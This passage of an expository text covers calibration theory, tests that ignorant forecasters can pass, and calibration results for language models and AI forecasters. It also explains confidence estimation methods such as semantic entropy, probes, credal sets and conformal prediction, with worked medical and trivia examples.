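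Dawid pointed out that this kind of correction conflicts with coherence. A coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run. If his 90% forecasts keep coming true 70% of the time, he has to blame bad luck, because switching to 70% would make him incoherent. No realistic forecaster is that certain, and Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence. People deciding how far to trust a model don't have to assume it is calibrated and can judge it by its track record.

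### Groups of patients and single patients

A model can be calibrated on average and still be miscalibrated for every group. Suppose the hospital's model gives each of 200 patients an 80% probability of being ill, and 160 of them turn out to be ill. If 90 of the 100 men and 70 of the 100 women are ill, the model's estimate is 10 percentage points too low for men and 10 too high for women.

Checking calibration on a few groups of cases may miss large errors in others. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives the example of a forecaster who always predicts a 50% chance of rain when the weather repeats a cycle of two dry days and two wet ones. His forecasts match the frequency of rain overall, on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days. But it always rains after two dry days, when his forecast is 50 percentage points too low.

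Multicalibration is a stricter standard that Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. The developer chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, such as women, people over 65 and patients with diabetes. Among the members of each group who receive the same forecast, the outcome must occur about as often as forecast. A woman over 65 with diabetes belongs to all three groups, and the model must be calibrated for each of them at once.

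The developer can achieve this by repeatedly finding a group and a forecast value for which the gap is too large, then shifting those forecasts by the size of the gap. Each correction reduces the average squared error by the share of patients affected times the square of the gap. If the developer corrects only gaps of at least 0.1 that affect at least 5% of patients, each correction reduces the error by at least 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. The error starts at no more than 1, so the procedure must stop within 2,000 corrections. The corrections can also improve discrimination by giving different forecasts to patients who previously had the same one.

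The calculation assumes that the developer knows the frequency in each group. With 400 records, ten forecast bins and two sexes, each combination contains an average of 20 patients. If 14 of the 20 are ill, the 95% interval for the true frequency is nearly 40 percentage points wide. Small groups are therefore the least protected against miscalibration, even though errors about them are the easiest to miss in an overall average.

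The developer cannot determine the probability for one patient by including more groups. She belongs to many groups with different frequencies of illness, and the data don't show which one is right for her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn described it in 1866. Narrowing the group doesn't solve it, because a group that matches her in every respect contains only her. The frequency in that group is 0 or 1, and nobody knows which until the diagnosis is certain.

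Two models can be multicalibrated for the same groups and still give the same patient different probabilities. Suppose that 70 of 100 women over 65 are ill. One model gives each of them a 70% probability of illness. Another uses a blood test to give 90% to 50 of them, of whom 45 are ill, and 50% to the other 50, of whom 25 are ill. Both models are calibrated for women over 65, but a new patient in that group with the higher-risk test result gets 70% from the first model and 90% from the second. If the developer adds groups defined by the test result, only the second model is calibrated for every group, but another test might divide the patients further.

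Dawid doubted that anyone could find a single day's true probability by picking out a set of days "identical in all relevant respects", or that different forecasters would agree on such a set. He preferred to treat a forecast as an estimate of the event itself. On this view, the model that uses the blood test is still better, with a Brier score of 0.17 for the 100 women compared with 0.21 for the other model. The doctor has good reason to use its 90% figure without believing that it is a fact about this patient.

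### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A forecaster who knows an event's base rate (its overall frequency) can pass a calibration test by predicting that rate every time. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can pass even without knowing the base rate. They describe forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent who decides whether it rains and knows the forecaster's method.

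If the method involves no chance, Nature can always win. It makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so that every forecast is at least 50 points away from the frequency that follows it. But if the forecaster can randomise, and Nature must choose the weather before seeing the result, there is a method that works against every sequence. For any small ε, once the number of days is large enough,

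Pr(calibration score < ε) > 1 − ε.

The later survey by Foster and Vohra gives a short proof. The forecaster chooses among the values 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy in advance, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed value. Over a long enough run, his expected calibration score would be at most 1/k. The minimax theorem applies to finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It shows that a player who can randomise can guarantee the same expected result without the announcement. The forecaster therefore has a randomised method that keeps his expected score at or below 1/k whatever Nature does, and he can make this bound as small as he likes by increasing k.

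One such method uses only the forecaster's own record. A forecast of 0% can only be too low and a forecast of 100% can only be too high, so unless some value has been exactly right so far, there must be two neighbouring values of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, choosing the odds so that his overall record gets no worse on average, whether or not it rains, apart from a small error due to the spacing of the values.

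Stricter tests of the same kind don't help. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni studied tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of days and give a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing. He proved that a forecaster with no knowledge can also have at least a 95% chance of passing any such test, whatever the sequence of outcomes. With Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra, he showed that an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated on many subsequences at once, such as the days that follow two dry ones. This is close to multicalibration for forecasts made one after another. Keeping the test secret makes no difference, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests.

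These methods need each outcome before they make the next forecast. A model with fixed weights that answers 300 questions before any are marked doesn't get this feedback, but it can still state the base rate. A deployed system does get it if its developer keeps recalibrating it on recent outcomes. A developer could therefore meet a requirement of low calibration error with a system that has no knowledge of its subject. Calibration is still worth requiring, because a doctor who acts on a predicted probability of 0.8 relies on about 80% of such patients being ill. But the requirement also has to include something that a system without knowledge of its subject cannot achieve.

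Foster and Hart recommend testing expertise by the Brier score, since a forecaster can't lower the refinement score without sorting the cases well. But no single pass mark would work. Nobody can expect to score below 0.25 on events as unpredictable as a fair coin, while always saying 5% scores 0.0475 on an event that happens 5% of the time. A regulator would have to compare the system with the base rate and with other forecasters on the same questions. Even then, a better score shows only that the system is the best of those compared, and its probabilities could still be far from the best available.

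In 2008, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed another test, cross-calibration, which checks whether a forecaster is calibrated on the occasions when a rival gave a particular forecast. Suppose a model always forecasts a 50% chance of rain, while a rival forecasts 90% on some days and 10% on others. If the rival is right, it rains on 90% of the days in the first group, so the model fails. An ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass this test if a rival knows the true probabilities. But Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed that the forecasters can all pass if none of them knows the true probabilities.

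Sandroni's result also assumes that the ignorant forecaster has unlimited computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test in which the outcomes can encode a number followed by its factors. An ignorant forecaster would have to factor large numbers to pass, which most computer scientists believe no efficient program can do. Nobody would use this test on a medical model, but it shows that a simple test can defeat an ignorant forecaster with limited computing time.

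### How well calibrated language models are

Researchers need to test language models on questions whose answers were not in the training data, such as questions about future events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which takes its questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. Nel gave five models 300 questions that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest date covered by any of the models' training data. Each model answered yes or no, then gave its confidence that the answer was "yes" as a number from 0 to 100. The answer was "yes" for 40% of the questions, so always saying 40% would have given a Brier score of 0.24.

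| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | "Yes" answers | Numbers in the upper half of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 74% | 0.120 | 0.227 | 109 | 123 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 74% | 0.284 | 0.339 | 96 | 257 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 82% | 0.297 | 0.346 | 72 | 180 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 79% | 0.298 | 0.347 | 81 | 222 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 80% | 0.395 | 0.433 | 69 | 299 |

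Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the base rate. GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning, had the worst calibration, and Nel concludes that such reasoning harms calibration.

The last two columns give a reason to doubt this. GPT-5.2 answered "yes" 69 times but wrote a number above 50 for all but one question. It probably wrote down its confidence in the answer it had given, while Nel scored the number as the probability of "yes". A correct "no" given with 95% confidence would then have counted as badly wrong. When GPT-5.2 wrote a number above 90, the event happened only about a third of the time, but the model's yes-or-no answer was wrong in just 28% of cases. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi show the same mismatch to a lesser degree, and Claude hardly shows it.

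The average confidence in the table is less affected, because it measures how sure the model was in either direction. It was higher than accuracy for all five models, by about 5 points for Claude, 15 for GPT-5.2 and 16 for Qwen. The finding that the models were overconfident therefore still holds, but the published errors probably exaggerate the overconfidence for every model except Claude. The published errors are also a poor basis for conclusions about extended reasoning, or for the claim that four of the models did worse than the base rate.

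Claude's figure of 0.120 also depends on the ten bins that Nel used. With five bins it would be 0.103, and with two it would be 0.078. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster had given the same probabilities, chance alone would have produced an error of about 0.06 with ten bins. Of the 20 events to which Claude gave more than 90%, 14 happened. The 95% interval for that proportion is about 48% to 85%, so Claude was probably overconfident at the top of the scale, but 20 events are too few to tell by how much.

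### Forecasting results in 2026

The best forecasting systems now combine several language models with news searches and other tools, and have become much more accurate. ForecastBench is a regularly updated benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms.

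A difference that is not statistically significant is weak evidence of equality. The human forecasts also date from 2024. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the newer questions but acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable over time. It has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a further objection that, with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the same objection applies to an analyst who runs many tests and reports the best result.

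Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a more direct comparison from January to April 2026. Ten professional forecasters and the leading bots answered the same 99 questions. The bots' combined forecast scored −1.25 relative to the professionals' combined forecast, where 0 means equal accuracy, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the score was −20.03. The scale is logarithmic, so on yes-or-no questions a score of −20 means the bots assigned about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. Individually, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

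An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to stringent head-to-head contests. It also notes that AI agents are sometimes overconfident in their reasoning.

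AI systems that do well on ordinary forecasting questions may not do well on conditional ones, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the Forecasting Research Institute is working on a new test.

These benchmarks and tournaments report overall accuracy but not calibration separately. Because the Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't, a system that matches superforecasters' Brier scores on the same questions can be worse calibrated only to the extent that it is better at telling those events apart. Anyone who plans to act on its 90% forecasts should still check how often those came true.

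### Whether calibration survives further training

A calibration result applies to the version of the model that was tested. When a developer trains the model further, it learns some answers and forgets others, and its confidence should change accordingly. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using versions of three open models saved at different points in pre-training. The researchers gave the models trivia questions and compared several ways of estimating confidence.

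The evaluation covered the full set of questions and, separately, those that one version of a model answered correctly and another answered incorrectly. A good estimate should be higher for the version that answered correctly. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA.

| Source of the confidence estimate | All questions | Questions where correctness changed |
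|---|---|---|
| An earlier version's estimates, reused unchanged | 0.846 | 0.500 |
| Estimator trained on earlier versions | 0.860 | 0.688 |
| Probability the current version gives to its own answer | 0.903 | 0.808 |
| Estimator trained on the later versions themselves | 0.898 | 0.827 |

On the full set, estimates from the earlier version look almost as good as new ones, because most questions remain about as easy or hard as before. On the questions where the correctness of the model's answer changed, they are no better than guessing. A developer who checked an old confidence estimator on a standard benchmark could therefore conclude that it still worked, even though it didn't reflect what the model had learned since.

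Training an estimator on several versions usually helped. For the model Marin 8B, the score on the changed questions was 0.642 after training on a single earlier version and 0.806 after training on several. However, the advantage of training on the later versions largely disappeared when Wang and colleagues moved from trivia to biomedical questions, so an estimator that works for one subject may need new training data for another.

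Most of these results concern discrimination, despite the paper's title, but Wang and colleagues report calibration errors for some estimators. For the smaller Olmo 3 7B, an estimator trained on the later versions had an error of 0.032 on all TriviaQA questions and 0.061 on the changed ones. The experiments cover only pre-training, so they don't show what happens to a model's confidence when a developer fine-tunes it on human ratings or trains it to reason. A hospital whose supplier has done either since the last test would therefore have to measure calibration again on its own patients.

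## Obtaining a confidence figure and a guaranteed error rate

Measuring calibration requires a confidence figure for every answer, which a language model answering in prose doesn't automatically provide. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 ways of getting one, based on the probabilities of the output tokens, agreement among repeated answers, or confidence estimates in the model's output. Researchers can also train a probe on the model's internal activations. None of these methods guarantees an accurate figure. Conformal prediction guarantees an error rate, but for a set of answers instead of a single one.

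### Token probabilities and stated numbers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The model already computes these probabilities when it writes the answer. But the product falls with length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.60, and thirty give 0.21, so researchers often average over tokens instead. The figure also depends on wording. If a model assigns 0.45 to "10 cents" and 0.45 to "$0.10", it assigns 0.90 to the amount, but the figure for either answer is only 0.45.

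One way to avoid both problems is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability of the token "True". *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) also describes asking the model whether the information so far is enough to establish the answer. The two questions can have different answers, since a model may guess the right diagnosis before any test has ruled out other diagnoses.

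*CLSGen* (2026) notes that token probabilities depend on how the text divides into tokens and do not reflect the full reasoning process. A model has usually settled on an answer by the end of a page of reasoning, so it may give the final token a probability near 1 even if a second attempt would have reached a different answer. Users of many private models also can't see token probabilities or activations, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) points out, so they have to compare repeated answers or ask the model how confident it is.

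Asking a model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 adds one line of output and works with any model that follows instructions. The number is often too high. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more in the easier of two conditions. Its average confidence in these answers was 98.5%, but only 83% were right. The 95% interval for that accuracy is about 75% to 89%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

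GPT-5.6 Sol also put almost all its answers in that top band, so its numbers did little to separate good answers from bad ones. A developer who can see the token probabilities can get a finer figure. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model write a digit d from 0 to 9, treats each possible digit as a confidence of d/10 + 0.05, and averages these values, weighted by the probability the model gives each digit. A model that gives probability 0.6 to the digit 9 and 0.4 to the digit 7 has a confidence of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87.

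### Repeated samples and semantic entropy

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A user can ask the question 20 times and use the share of responses that match an answer as the confidence in that answer. This needs no access to the model's internals, but asking 20 times costs about 20 times as much as asking once.

In free text, somebody has to decide which answers match. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, which a second language model or a classifier can judge. If group i contains a share pᵢ of the samples, the semantic entropy is

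H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose a user asks a model ten times where a treaty was signed. It answers "Paris" four times, "In Paris" twice, "Paris, France" once, "Lyon" twice and "Geneva" once. Grouping the answers by meaning gives groups of 7, 2 and 1, so the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. Counting each wording separately would give 1.47, because the three ways of saying Paris would count as disagreement. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if they all had different meanings.

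*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) converts entropy, which is not itself a probability, into a confidence that is 1 when the entropy is zero and falls towards 0 as the entropy grows. One formula with this property, e^(−H), gives 0.45 for the treaty, while the share of Paris answers is 0.70. Both figures come from the same ten answers, and only comparing them with outcomes can show which is closer to the model's accuracy.

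A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer looks certain. If it has wrongly learned that the treaty was signed in Lyon, it will give that answer in all ten samples, and the entropy will be zero. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 answered 48 hard multiple-choice science questions ten times each. On average, 94% of its samples agreed, but the majority answer was right on only 58% of the questions. The paper calls this check exploratory. With 48 questions, the accuracy could be anywhere from about 44% to 71%, which is still far below 94%. The paper also observes that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate, at 63%, but 48 questions are too few to support that comparison.

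Sampling can also make a model look less certain than it should. A model asked ten times to name a side effect of aspirin may give ten different correct answers, which produces the maximum entropy.

### Probes

A probe for confidence takes the model's activations as input and returns a probability that the answer is right. Training one requires access to the activations and a set of answers marked right or wrong. A trained probe takes little compute to run because it needs no extra samples. In 2024, Jannik Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the model, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes.

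A probe learns from the mistakes in its training data and may not detect others. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) counts a failure as missed if the probe gives the wrong answer at least a 50% chance of being right. Its probes missed failures more often on problems beyond the model's ability than on problems the model nearly solved. This is a serious weakness, since users most need a warning on problems the model can't solve.

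Probes may also stop working when the model changes. Wang and colleagues tested a related method, fine-tuning versions of Olmo 3 7B to state their confidence. An estimator trained on a version from 10% of the way through pre-training had an area under the ROC curve of 0.870 on the finished model. One trained on the finished model scored only 0.671 on the early version, perhaps because it relied on features the early version had not yet developed.

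They also tried a separate model trained to judge other models' answers. On questions where the correctness of the answer had changed, it did about as well as the best estimator for Olmo 3 7B but worse for larger models. It was less often able to answer the larger models' questions itself, and the scores from this kind of judge partly reflect its own knowledge.

### How the methods compare

A model's activations determine its token probabilities, which determine how probable each meaning is. Each step can only lose information, so a method that uses the activations has at least as much information as one that uses sampled answers. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) measured how much is lost in practice in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*. They trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right, starting with the meanings of 20 sampled answers and adding more internal information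 at each step. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for two models on two sets of factual questions.

| Information available | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 |
| Also activations | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 |
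| Also the output of each component | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.913 |

Sampled answers already contained most of the signal, though the activations added some. For Qwen, the activations helped most with the model's confident errors, which sampling tends to miss. All the classifiers learned from labelled answers. The ready-made scores that Liang and colleagues tested, including semantic entropy, did no better than the corresponding classifier and often did worse.

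Other recent comparisons also give probes little or no advantage. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which tested models that write code, a probe scored 0.842 and token entropy 0.838 for one model. For another, the probe scored 0.677 and the log probability of the output 0.703. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that probes matched or beat output-based confidence on the raw figures. After Platt scaling, which uses labelled answers to fit an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, the output-based figures generally had the lower calibration error, although a simple probe still had the best Brier score.

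Semantic entropy is not always worth the extra computation either. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, drew 16 samples per question from Gemma 2 9B. On three tests with short free-text answers, semantic entropy was worse at detecting the model's errors than the entropy of the first answer token, which requires only one pass. On conversational questions about a passage, semantic entropy scored 0.709 and first-token entropy scored 0.786. Semantic entropy was zero on most of those questions, so it could not rank them.

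These experiments used small models whose weights are public, and the ranking of methods could differ for the largest models. Differences between models can also be larger than differences between methods. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a calibration error of 0.086, compared with 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A hospital should therefore test the cheapest method its supplier allows, on its own model and questions, before paying for a more elaborate one.

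### Uncertainty from chance and from ignorance

A doctor may give a patient a 50% chance of recovery because half of all such patients recover whatever anyone does, or because she knows nothing about the disease. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty, so the distinction affects whether collecting more is worthwhile.

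The Bayesian version considers every model θ that might be true, weighted by its probability, and splits the entropy of the prediction y into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of y given θ + mutual information between y and θ.

The first part measures chance, and the second measures uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose two models are equally probable. If both give the patient a 50% chance of recovery, the total entropy is 1 bit, and all of it is chance. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit. But each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits come from not knowing which model is right.

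The boundary between chance and ignorance depends on what information the observer may use. Liang and colleagues cite an argument by Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman that two classes may overlap when one feature is available and separate when a second is added. For example, if blood pressure alone can't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones, the remaining uncertainty looks like chance, but it was ignorance if a blood test can distinguish them.

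The distinction is harder to draw for language models, which have too many weights for anyone to work out a probability distribution over all the models that might be true. Users can also ask ambiguous questions. South Africa has three capitals, one for each branch of government, so when a user asks for "the capital", it may be unclear which one they mean. A clarifying question would resolve this uncertainty, but more information about South Africa would not. Michael Kirchhof and colleagues argued in 2025 that the standard definitions contradict each other once a model can interact with people in this way.

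*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) tries to draw the distinction anyway. Its method has a model write five clarified versions of a question and answer each one ten times. The method counts disagreement between versions as chance, because it suggests that the question is ambiguous, and disagreement within a version as ignorance. The formula is the Bayesian one with clarifications in place of models, but the labels are swapped, so mutual information measures chance and the average remaining entropy measures ignorance.

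The results give limited support to the split. The chance component distinguished questions labelled as ambiguous from others with an area under the ROC curve of only 0.53 to 0.63, not much better than guessing. The ignorance component predicted that none of the 50 answers would be right better than total uncertainty did, but only by 0.012 on average. Both components are zero if a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

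The distinction is still useful when a developer specifies what further information is available, such as a reply from the user, a search or another test. The developer can then measure how much that information reduces the uncertainty, without deciding whether the remaining uncertainty is due to chance.

### Credal sets

A single probability of 0.5 does not show whether it comes from chance or from ignorance. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the evidence does not rule out, so it gives a range of probabilities for each answer. The range for heads is very narrow if a coin has been tossed a million times and landed heads half the time, but it might run from 0 to 1 if the coin may be bent and nobody has tossed it.

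Computing a credal set usually requires training several models. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) avoids this by adjusting the outputs of a single trained model. It finds how far each answer's probability can move before the fit to the training data worsens by more than a chosen fraction. The method works for TabPFN, the network for small tables.

Manchingal and colleagues built credal sets for language models by fine-tuning five adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, on the same data with different settings. An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. The system excludes any answer whose upper probability is below another answer's lower probability. If only one answer remains, the system commits to it. Otherwise, it returns all the remaining answers.

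Suppose the adapters give answer A probabilities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.35, and answer B probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50. A's lower probability, 0.35, is below B's upper probability, 0.50, so the system returns both answers, even though A's average is 0.66 and B's is 0.23. For free text, the system writes out the most promising answers and groups them by meaning. It then adds the total probability of the remaining answers to each group's upper probability, which makes the system more cautious.

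On multiple-choice questions, the systems gave a single answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. They gave a single answer less often when the evidence was bad. On questions about a passage, they did so 31% to 48% of the time with the correct passage and 4% to 8% of the time when the researchers replaced it with a wrong one.

The credal set's own contribution is less clear. When each method answered the 80% of passage questions it was most confident about, the credal version of Gemma was right on 85.0%, compared with 77.5% to 78.0% for semantic entropy. But semantic entropy used the original Gemma, without the fine-tuning, and simply averaging the five fine-tuned adapters gave 84.5%. The credal set had a clearer advantage in detecting replaced passages on Gemma, but on one of the other two base models, a score based on averaging detected them better.

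Running the method takes five times as much compute as running a single model. All five adapters share the same base model, so they can all repeat an error it has learned. Adding adapters can only widen the ranges, so their width depends partly on how many adapters the developer uses. The ranges also have no guarantee, and on multiple-choice questions they contained the observed accuracy in 24 of 30 confidence bins.

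### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a possible answer fits the case according to the model. One simple choice is 1 minus the model's probability for the answer. The hospital takes patients whose diagnosis it already knows, and whom the model was not trained on, and calculates the score of the correct diagnosis for each. To allow an error rate of α with n such patients, it sets the cutoff at the score with rank

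k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up,

counting from the smallest. With 99 patients and an error rate of 10%, k is 0.9 × 100, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new patient, the hospital reports every diagnosis with a score no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.75, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.25. For a patient whose three possible diagnoses have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains only the first, while for a patient with 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28, it contains all three.

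The set will contain the correct diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%, provided the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable. This means that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable, as it is when all of them are independent draws from one source. If the scores of the correct diagnoses for all 100 patients are ranked from lowest to highest and there are no ties, the new patient is therefore equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. Her correct diagnosis is in the set if its score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99. This happens exactly when at most 89 of those scores are lower than hers, which means her rank is 90 or lower. The probability of that is 90/100, and ties can only raise it.

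The proof does not require the model to be accurate or its probabilities to be calibrated. The scores could come from token probabilities, a stated confidence figure or a probe. A bad model will give high scores to many correct diagnoses, which raises the cutoff and makes the sets larger.

The number of checked cases limits how low an error rate the hospital can choose. With eight patients and an error rate of 10%, the formula gives rank 9, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every diagnosis. A 10% error rate requires at least nine checked cases, and a 1% rate at least 99. The guarantee is an average over all the batches of patients the hospital might have checked. If cases are independent and there are no ties, the true coverage at a 10% error rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across batches of 99 patients, and about 1 point across batches of 999.

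### What the guarantee leaves out

Exchangeability fails when the new patients differ from the old ones. If the model that relied on the make of scanner gives the disease a probability below 0.25 for every patient at the second hospital, every set will omit the disease. If a quarter of those patients have it, the error rate will be 25% instead of 10%. The sets will be small, suggesting high confidence, so nobody could detect the problem without checking diagnoses at the second hospital. Staff there can then use those diagnoses to calculate a new cutoff, which will restore the guarantee but make the sets larger.

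Even without such a shift, the guarantee applies to patients as a whole, not to each patient. Suppose 80% of patients have common conditions. If the sets include the correct diagnosis for 95% of these patients and 70% of the others, overall coverage is still 90%. Sets with a single diagnosis can also be right less than 90% of the time. Even a useless procedure could meet the guarantee by ignoring the patient and returning every diagnosis 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

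Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual patient and still give small sets for patients with rare results. A patient may have a combination of test results so rare that it almost certainly doesn't appear among the checked cases. Those cases will then almost certainly be the same whether patients with her exact results have condition A or condition B, so the method will produce the same sets. To guarantee 90% coverage either way, the sets have to include A about 90% of the time and B just as often, and the same goes for every other possible condition. Her set will therefore usually contain nearly every condition. Making it smaller requires an assumption about how similar patients resemble her, as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

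A hospital can get a guarantee for each group by calculating a separate cutoff for each one, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. As with multicalibration, small groups are the least protected, because having few checked cases makes their cutoffs unreliable or their prediction sets very large.

### Sets of free-text answers

A set of diagnoses is easy to build because the hospital can list all the possibilities. Nobody can list every possible free-text answer, so Azizi's method samples 50 answers and groups them by meaning. In the simplest version, a group's score is the share of samples in more common groups. In the treaty example, Paris has a score of 0, Lyon 0.7 and Geneva 0.9, so a cutoff of 0.75 gives the set {Paris, Lyon}. The full method adjusts the cutoff for each question using the estimates of chance and ignorance, but this hardly changed the average set size.

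If the treaty was signed in Vienna, no cutoff helps, because Vienna is not among the sampled answers. Across 30 combinations of language model and question set, the answer sets contained the right answer about 65% of the time on average, although the target was 90%. This shortfall does not contradict the theorem. When the right answer is missing from the samples in more than 10% of the checked cases, the cutoff rises to its maximum. The theorem then requires a set containing every possible answer, but the system can only return the answers it sampled.

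The resulting sets can be small and still often omit the right answer. On a test of obscure facts, Qwen3-8B's sets averaged 1.8 answers per question and contained the right one 37% of the time. Increasing the model's size from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the share of questions with a right answer among the samples only from 61% to 66%.

The guarantee does hold for questions whose right answer is among the samples, if the hospital calculates the cutoff from such questions alone. But nobody knows in advance which new questions those are, so Azizi trained a classifier to predict from a question's wording whether the samples will include the right answer. If a fraction ρ of the questions it selects have no right answer among the samples, coverage for the selected questions is between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ. With a target of 90% (α = 0.1) and ρ = 0.2, that range is 70% to 80%. Average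 coverage for the selected questions was 74%.

Another version can add "none of these" to the set, which counts as correct if the right answer is missing. This raised average coverage to 92%, but the system added "none of these" for 46% of questions, and the right answer was missing in only 57% of those.

In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted the method to longer answers. They split an answer into separate claims and remove the least certain ones, using checked examples to determine how many to remove so that, with a chosen probability, everything left is correct. A summary of a patient's history might lose the date of an operation but keep the fact that it took place. The guarantee still depends on exchangeability. A system can meet it by deleting almost everything, so its developer should also report how much of each answer remains.

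## When the evidence is enough to answer

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how bad a wrong answer would be compared with no answer. A 75% chance of being right may be enough to suggest a book, but not to rule out a heart attack. Even a well-calibrated confidence figure is therefore not enough on its own to decide whether the model should answer.

### The answer threshold

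Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining (declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know") scores 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above 0 only if p is greater than

L / (1 + L),

which is the answer threshold. With L = 3, the threshold is 0.75. A model that answers when p is 0.60 has an expected score of 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60, so it would do better to abstain. With L = 0, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess.

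Under the same rule, answering is justified when the odds of being right exceed L, so the penalty determines how much evidence is needed. The doctor's initial credence of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.43. If the tests err independently, each positive result multiplies those odds by 4. One positive result raises them to 1.71, which is enough when L is 1. Two raise them to 6.9, which is enough when L is 3, and three raise them to 27, which is enough when L is 9.

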